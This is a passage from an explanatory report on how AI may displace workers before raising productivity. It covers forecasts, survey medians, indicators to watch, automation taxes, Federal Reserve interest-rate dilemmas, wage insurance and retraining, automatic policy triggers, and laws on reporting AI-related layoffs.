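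New companies built around AI could shorten the delay, since they have no old process to replace. One forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* expects such companies to take several years to displace established ones. The same forecaster notes that the number of photographic process workers, whose technology was already practically obsolete, fell by half between 2010 and 2015, or about 13 percent a year.

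Forecasts based only on capabilities tend to leave this time out. For instance, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* estimates productivity growth of 20 percent, but it assumes that the economy's mix of tasks stays fixed.

### How Amodei's and McKinsey's forecasts stand

Dario Amodei's best-known forecast, reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), is that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent in one to five years. That period runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, so the predicted rise has not happened yet, but three and a half years remain.

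Reaching even 10 percent unemployment by the deadline would take about 10 million more unemployed people, or roughly 240,000 a month. That monthly figure is about twenty times Goldman Sachs's June estimate of AI's drag on job growth. Amodei said "could" and gave no probability, so low unemployment in 2030 would not strictly prove him wrong.

Amodei repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay, but by May he was giving a different account of AI and jobs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, had found no material rise in American unemployment from AI.

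McCrory also worked with Korinek and other economists on Anthropic's three scenarios. Only the extreme one, with unemployment of nearly 12 percent, reaches Amodei's range. In that scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. Anyone who expects 10 percent unemployment for the reasons in this model should also expect extraordinary growth. If growth is still around 2.5 percent in 2028, that forecast will look much weaker, even before its deadline. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two should show how quickly AI is improving and spreading, though other economic shocks could obscure the early signs.

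The McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, projects that 6 to 16 million American workers may need to change occupation by 2035, according to Lichtenberg. The midpoint is about 7 percent of current employees, close to Goldman's estimate that AI could displace up to 9 percent. But McKinsey is counting changes of occupation, which could happen without any rise in unemployment. Testing the projection would require records of who changed occupation, why, and whether the new job paid less.

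### What surveys imply about the order

Karger and colleagues asked economists about both jobs and productivity, so the survey gives an idea of which they expect to change first. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included a "rapid" scenario in which AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave that scenario a 14 percent chance. The table shows the economists' median forecasts. Growth rates are yearly averages over about five years, and labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

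| | 2025 | Expected, 2030 | If AI progress is rapid, 2030 | Expected, 2050 | If AI progress is rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |

Much of the fall in participation reflects an aging population. To isolate AI's part, Karger and colleagues compared the rapid scenario with one of slow progress. Participation was about 2 percentage points lower in the rapid scenario by 2030 and about 4 points lower by 2050. Economists therefore expect roughly half of that loss to come in the same years as the jump in TFP growth, and the rest later. These figures are medians of separate questions, so any one economist may not hold that combination of views. Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts completed the survey, although the researchers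 adjusted the economists' results for differences in experience and region.

Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected unemployment of only 6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They thought many people who lost work to AI would stop looking for jobs. The unemployment rate would then be a poor measure of displacement.

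AI may already be overtaking these scenarios. In the slow one, which economists gave a 39 percent chance, AI in 2030 handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. A score of 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index suggests that AI is close to that level four years early, although the index is not limited to software. Economists would presumably now expect faster progress, but their growth forecasts might barely change. Money and Banking notes that disagreement about AI's capabilities explained only a tiny fraction of the variation in the survey's 2030 growth forecasts. Disagreement about the economic effects of those capabilities explained roughly 16 percent, about 50 times as much.

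Forecasters on the platform Metaculus currently expect American employment to be 1 percent above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5 percent below it in 2030 and 4 percent below it in 2035. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will grow by about 3 percent over the decade. In the first round of Metaculus forecasts, forecasters expected employment to fall by about 3 percent by 2035 and labor productivity to rise by about 25 percent over the decade, or 2.3 percent a year. That is no faster than productivity has grown recently, so they expected employment to fall without productivity growth speeding up further.

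Conventional forecasters expect little disruption. The 32 forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) predicted unemployment of 4.2 to 4.3 percent and GDP growth of 2.1 to 2.4 percent a year from 2026 to 2029. A panel surveyed by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) expected unemployment of about 4.4 percent at the end of 2026, which now looks slightly too high. But unemployment fell in November because people left the labor force, so the panel may have been more accurate about the demand for workers than about the unemployment rate.

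Steady national figures could still hide sudden losses in particular jobs. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026), the labor economist Guy Berger expects the overall change to take years and probably decades, but to consist of many separate transitions, some of them rapid. He also expects recessions to remain the main cause of high unemployment.

### Which indicators to watch

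Weekly unemployment claims and monthly hiring figures are the most timely official signs of trouble in the job market. Claims miss people who have never had a job, and the hiring figures do not identify occupations exposed to AI. Payroll processors such as ADP can track hiring in those occupations, but only at their client companies. The Census Bureau asks businesses about AI use every two weeks, which helps track adoption but not its effects.

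Money and Banking recommends watching the share of work hours in which people use AI and AI's share of electricity consumption, because both should differ sharply between slow and rapid AI progress. Neither measure would show whether job losses or productivity gains come first. The share of work hours is also hard to measure, with estimates for late 2024 ranging from 1.3 to 5.4 percent.

Figures for payroll employment and output per hour are published fairly quickly, but revisions can change the apparent order of events, as they did for 2025. Forecasters should save the figures available on the day of each forecast. Otherwise, anyone checking the forecast later may credit the forecaster with information that nobody had at the time.

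No official source provides the most important data, which would link a firm's use of AI to its later staff numbers, output and prices. Money and Banking proposes that the statistical agencies build such a source together. Researchers could then check whether a firm cut hiring before or after its output per hour rose. The records would still miss firms that stopped hiring without adopting AI, so surveys would also need to ask employers whether they were hiring less because of what they expected AI to do.

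## When governments and central banks should act

If AI displaces workers before it raises productivity, governments have to support them before there is extra income to tax. But a government that acts on a false alarm may waste money or hold back a useful technology. When to act depends on whether acting too late or acting needlessly would do more harm.

Let *p* be the probability that AI is displacing many workers, *F* the cost of acting when it isn't, and *L* the cost of doing nothing when it is. Acting is worthwhile if:

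*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*)

Suppose, for illustration, that a false alarm would cost $10 billion and inaction $90 billion. A government should then act once the probability that AI is displacing workers passes 10 percent. If each mistake would cost $50 billion, it should wait until the probability passes 50 percent. A government can therefore start a policy on weak evidence if the policy would cost little when unneeded, but it needs much stronger evidence for one that might slow the whole economy.

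Governments can also borrow, which most displaced workers can't. Suppose a million people who earned $65,000 a year lose their jobs and receive 40 percent of their old pay. That costs $26 billion a year, less than 0.1 percent of American GDP, so the government could easily pay it before any productivity gain. Supporting ten million people at the same rate would cost $260 billion a year, and the debt would grow until the gain arrived. If the automation raised productivity only slightly, the gain might never be large enough to repay the debt.

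### Taxing automation during a transition

Some economists would tax automation temporarily to give workers time to adjust. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that such a tax can make the economy more efficient, even if the government is not trying to reduce inequality.

In their model, firms can automate some occupations but not others. Automation raises output but lowers pay in the occupations it affects. Workers there get only occasional chances to move and may be unemployed or retraining for a while. When they switch, they lose 18 percent of their productivity because some of their skills don't transfer. They also can't borrow against future earnings.

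Suppose slower automation would give a displaced worker $1,000 more this year but $1,200 less in five years. A worker who could borrow at 2 percent should refuse this trade, because repaying a $1,000 loan after five years would cost only about $1,100. But a worker who is behind on the rent and can't get a loan may accept it. Firms use the market interest rate to decide how much to automate, so they ignore how badly these workers need money early on and automate too much too soon.

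Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, recommend a similar tax for a different reason, to spare displaced workers some of the hardship. In their model, pay in an automated job falls until a person costs no more than the technology:

wage = cost of the technology × (1 + tax rate)

A small tax raises the wages of everyone still in those jobs while deterring only firms that expected to save very little, so it mostly stops so-so automation. In the earlier example, an AI service costing 9.5 replaced ten workers paid 1 each. A 6 percent tax would raise its cost to 10.07, and the firm would keep its staff. If the service cost 2, the tax would raise that to 2.12, and the firm would still automate.

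Both studies fitted their models to the decline of routine work in the United States since the 1980s. The table measures welfare as an equivalent change in consumption.

| | Beraja and Zorzi | Lehr and Restrepo |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tax on automation | 6.5 to 7% | 7 to 16% |
| How long it lasts | About 25 years | Decades, but falling steadily |
| Effect on workers in automated jobs | +0.8% | +2 to 4 points |
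| Effect on other workers | −0.2% | −1 to −2 points |

Under Beraja and Zorzi's tax, half of the automation takes 22 years to complete instead of 16. The tax raises overall welfare by only 0.20 percent, and later generations lose slightly. Their 2022 working paper, *Inefficient Automation*, had put the overall gain at 4 percent, so the direction of the result is more dependable than its size.

Neither study supports slowing AI research. Lehr and Restrepo calculated that if the technology behind routine automation had improved half as fast, welfare would have been 0.42 percent lower, even with no tax. Slower research delays the most valuable automation along with the least valuable, and it raises no revenue.

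These results are hard to apply to AI in practice. The tax does the most good early, before much displacement is visible. Beraja and Zorzi found larger gains from intervening when wages diverge faster than they did after 1980, but faster change would also leave governments less time to notice. The same AI subscription can also help one clerk and replace another, so a tax on AI would fall on both uses.

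A tax could also give workers less reason to leave declining jobs. Lehr and Restrepo found that this effect calls for phasing out the tax sooner and, in some cases, subsidizing automation later. Their tax calculations also omit the benefits that one firm's adoption brings to others, as when competitors copy a process it developed at its own expense. These benefits could be large, judging by the J-curve model's emphasis on new methods. If so, the best policy might be a smaller subsidy instead of a tax.

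Governments could instead try to speed up the productivity gains. In *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?*, Hazan (2026) recommends that Europe invest in skills, help small firms adopt AI and help companies reorganize. Only 17 percent of small European firms use AI, compared with 52 percent of large ones. Hazan also cites a finding by the software company Workday that checking and correcting AI's output took up 37 to 40 percent of the time AI seemed to save. Better working methods could recover some of that time, though the people who now check the output might then lose work.

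### Unemployment that lower interest rates may not cure

The U.S. Federal Reserve tries to keep employment high and inflation near 2 percent, mainly by changing interest rates. In an ordinary recession, it cuts rates so that people and businesses spend more and employers hire again. Lower rates may not help a claims clerk whose job software now does. If employers want electricians and the unemployed are clerks, extra spending will mostly raise electricians' wages and prices.

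Fed governor Lisa Cook (2026) warned in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* that during an AI productivity boom, higher unemployment might not mean the economy had spare capacity, so cutting interest rates could add to inflation. She thought education and workforce policies might be better suited to addressing that unemployment.

The Fed would first have to recognize what kind of unemployment it was facing. Another Fed governor, Michael Barr (2026), pointed out in a speech the same month, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, that policymakers may struggle to tell structural unemployment from an ordinary downturn while it is happening. Economists usually look at job vacancies, and if these stay high while unemployment rises, workers probably lack the skills employers want. But displacement by AI can remove vacancies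 too, so it could look just like a recession.

Blaming technology too readily is also dangerous. The writer Matthew Yglesias argues that the job market recovered slowly under President Obama because policymakers feared inflation and accepted the slow pace, not because of machines. After the pandemic, policymakers made different choices, and employment recovered quickly. If the Fed wrongly decided that AI had made unemployment permanent, it might not cut interest rates when doing so could help people find work.

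### How much growth causes inflation

The Fed also has to judge how fast the economy can grow without pushing up inflation. Roughly:

sustainable growth = growth in available hours of work + growth in output per hour

Suppose available hours grow by 0.4 percent a year. If productivity grows by 1.5 percent, as it did from 2007 to 2019, the economy can expand by 1.9 percent a year. If productivity grows by 2.3 percent, as it has since late 2019, it can expand by 2.7 percent. Spending growth of 2.6 percent would be inflationary in the first case but not in the second.

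If the Fed doesn't recognize a productivity gain, it could keep interest rates too high and cause unemployment that people might blame on AI. In 1996, Fed chairman Alan Greenspan argued against raising rates because he suspected that official figures understated productivity, and later revisions proved him right.

Unmeasured productivity does not always justify lower interest rates, though. In a J-curve's investment phase, the output missing from the statistics consists of new procedures and training, which consumers cannot buy. Workers still spend the wages they earn producing it, so it does not relieve shortages of goods until the new methods start to increase supply.

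Fed officials disagree about what AI means for interest rates. Kevin Warsh, the current chairman, has argued that AI could let the economy grow faster without worsening inflation, which could allow lower rates (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). Many of his colleagues worry more about the data center boom, which has raised demand for chips, electricity and copper. Smartphone prices rose at a record pace in October, and after that month's inflation figures were released, many of these officials signaled support for further rate increases.

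Barr concluded in February that AI was unlikely to justify lower rates, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed’s Barr signals patience on rates, warns AI boom could be inflationary* (2026). Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said in November that a lasting rise in productivity growth could push rates up, because firms would want to borrow more to invest. Cook thought the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows the economy, might be higher during the building boom and fall later.

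Much of this disagreement is about timing. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, calls Warsh's view a long-run bet at a time when AI is adding to inflation. A central bank that cut rates now because it expected a productivity gain in 2030 would make the same kind of mistake as a company that dismisses staff before its software works.

Warsh has also acknowledged that growth could stay above its long-run average while automation pushes unemployment above the level consistent with full employment. This was one of three scenarios he described in November, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). He presented them as illustrations, not forecasts.

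### Support for displaced workers

Governments can choose among policies that help at different stages.

| Policy | When people benefit | Who misses out | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Within weeks of losing a job | Graduates nobody hired | Low |
| Wage insurance | On starting a lower-paid job | People still out of work | Low |
| Retraining | After months or years | People who can't afford to study | Tuition and lost working time |
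| Public jobs | Once agencies have organized the work | People unable to do those jobs | High if other employers need the workers |
| Tax on using AI | While firms are deciding whether to automate | People already displaced | Slower adoption of useful AI |

Workers can collect unemployment insurance without proving that AI caused their job loss. Most American states pay it for up to 26 weeks, which may be too short for someone whose whole occupation is shrinking. It also does little about weak hiring, the clearest sign of displacement so far.

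Wage insurance makes up part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a lower-paid one. The United States offered it to some workers over 50 who had lost jobs to imports, paying half the difference for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just above and below the age cutoff. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the program paid for itself. Wage insurance therefore looks like a good policy to introduce early, though AI might leave fewer jobs for people to return to.

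Retraining has a mixed record. A large randomized trial of federal job programs found that career advice and help with job searches raised earnings, but access to training funds added nothing over the first 30 months. Programs that prepare people for jobs in a particular industry have done better. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed randomized trials of such programs and found earnings gains of 12 to 34 percent. However, these programs served low-wage applicants screened for motivation and ability, so a 50-year-old accountant might benefit less. Governments also have to guess which jobs AI won't have taken over by the time the training ends.

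Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argued in a November 2026 essay that governments should aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He noted that workers can demand better pay and conditions when employers compete for staff. Representative Greg Casar similarly proposed in The American Prospect an AI tax to fund a jobs program inspired by the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Depression.

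Sperling's plan depends on revenue that may arrive after the job losses. The government could borrow until then, but it would commit to paying salaries before knowing how large the productivity gain would be. Public jobs would also make the gain harder to interpret. Clerks who became public caregivers would no longer count in business-sector hours, so headline productivity would rise even though they worked as many hours as before.

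Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won’t Help the AI Job Transition* that such safety nets have failed in the past and could leave millions of workers idle. Idleness is a more serious concern with long-term cash payments than with wage insurance, which people receive only if they work. The labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards doesn't expect AI to make large numbers of Americans permanently idle but still wants the government to repair the safety net now, according to Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*. Her position makes sense if better support would help people who lose jobs for any reason.

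### Taxes that raise money and taxes that slow automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that in their model of competing firms, a tax on profits doesn't change how much firms automate. If replacing ten workers raises a firm's profit from 5 to 5.5, a 20 percent tax reduces these amounts to 4 and 4.4, so the firm still earns more by automating. To change the firm's decision, a tax has to fall on automation itself, for example as a charge for each job automated.

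A profits tax is therefore better suited to paying for support, particularly while workers' share of output is at a record low. But it might also discourage investment or lead companies to report profits abroad.

A tax high enough to stop automation would raise no money, because there would be no automation left to tax. In the long-run model in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), this happens at a rate of 58.9 percent. A government that wants both to slow automation and to raise money for displaced workers has to set a lower rate, which would slow automation without stopping it and raise some revenue.

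Public ownership is another way to share the gains. The Washington Examiner's *Your job is AI-proof. Your tax dollars aren't* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 a public fund with stakes in the major AI companies, and that President Trump has floated a different ownership plan. Share prices can rise years before productivity does, so a fund could have money to spend sooner than a tax on profits would raise it. But shares may also fall just when workers need help, as in one of Warsh's scenarios, where disappointing returns on AI bring down share prices and raise unemployment.

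### Automatic triggers

Legislators could avoid having to judge when to act by passing a law that takes effect when a statistic reaches a set level. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed such a rule for recessions. It would send people money when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months.

The rule would miss gradual displacement. A half-point rise in the unemployment rate is about 850,000 people, so the number of unemployed would have to grow by roughly 70,000 a month for a year to trigger the rule. Goldman's June estimate of AI's drag on job growth was at most about a fifth of that monthly increase. The rule would also miss people who stop looking for work, as many did in November 2026.

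Sahm's rule can also give false alarms. It signaled a recession in the summer of 2024, but none followed. Even a statistic that gave a false alarm in only 2 percent of months would have a 70 percent chance of giving at least one over five years, if errors were independent from month to month. Waiting for several bad months in a row would reduce the risk but delay the help.

More specific statistics have their own problems:

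| Trigger | Delay | How it could misfire |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs that companies attribute to AI | Days | One large announcement, or a change in the explanations companies give |
| Employment of young people in exposed occupations | Weeks or months | Higher interest rates or the end of a hiring boom |
| Falling hours with rising output per hour | One to three months, before later revisions | An ordinary recovery in which firms delay hiring |

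A trigger of 20,000 AI-attributed layoffs a month would have been met in May and November 2026 but not in October. A trigger based on hiring in occupations exposed to AI might have been met in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. Using several statistics together would prevent some of these mistakes but would take longer.

When deciding whether to act, governments should weigh the size of the response as carefully as the choice of statistic. A single weak signal might be enough to justify extending unemployment benefits in the affected states, since the extra money would go only to people without work. A national tax on automation should require several signals that persist after the data are revised. Wage insurance needs no national trigger, because payments begin when an individual worker takes a lower-paid job.

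### Laws on reporting AI job cuts

Since March 2025, New York has asked employers filing legally required notices of large layoffs whether automation, including AI, contributed. In the first few months, no employer said it had. AI may not have caused any of the layoffs, but companies also had little reason to say so if it had, and the notices don't cover hiring freezes.

Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a broader federal bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report quarterly to the Labor Department on AI-related layoffs, hires and retraining, and on positions left unfilled because of AI. Counting unfilled positions would improve on layoff notices, but the reports would still miss jobs that a growing company never created, and managers would still decide which changes to attribute to AI.

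In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration also told the statistical agencies to study AI's effects on work using data they already collect, and called for a research hub at the Labor Department. This approach avoids asking companies whether AI caused them to hire fewer people. They may not know, though they do know how many people they hired and what they spent on AI.
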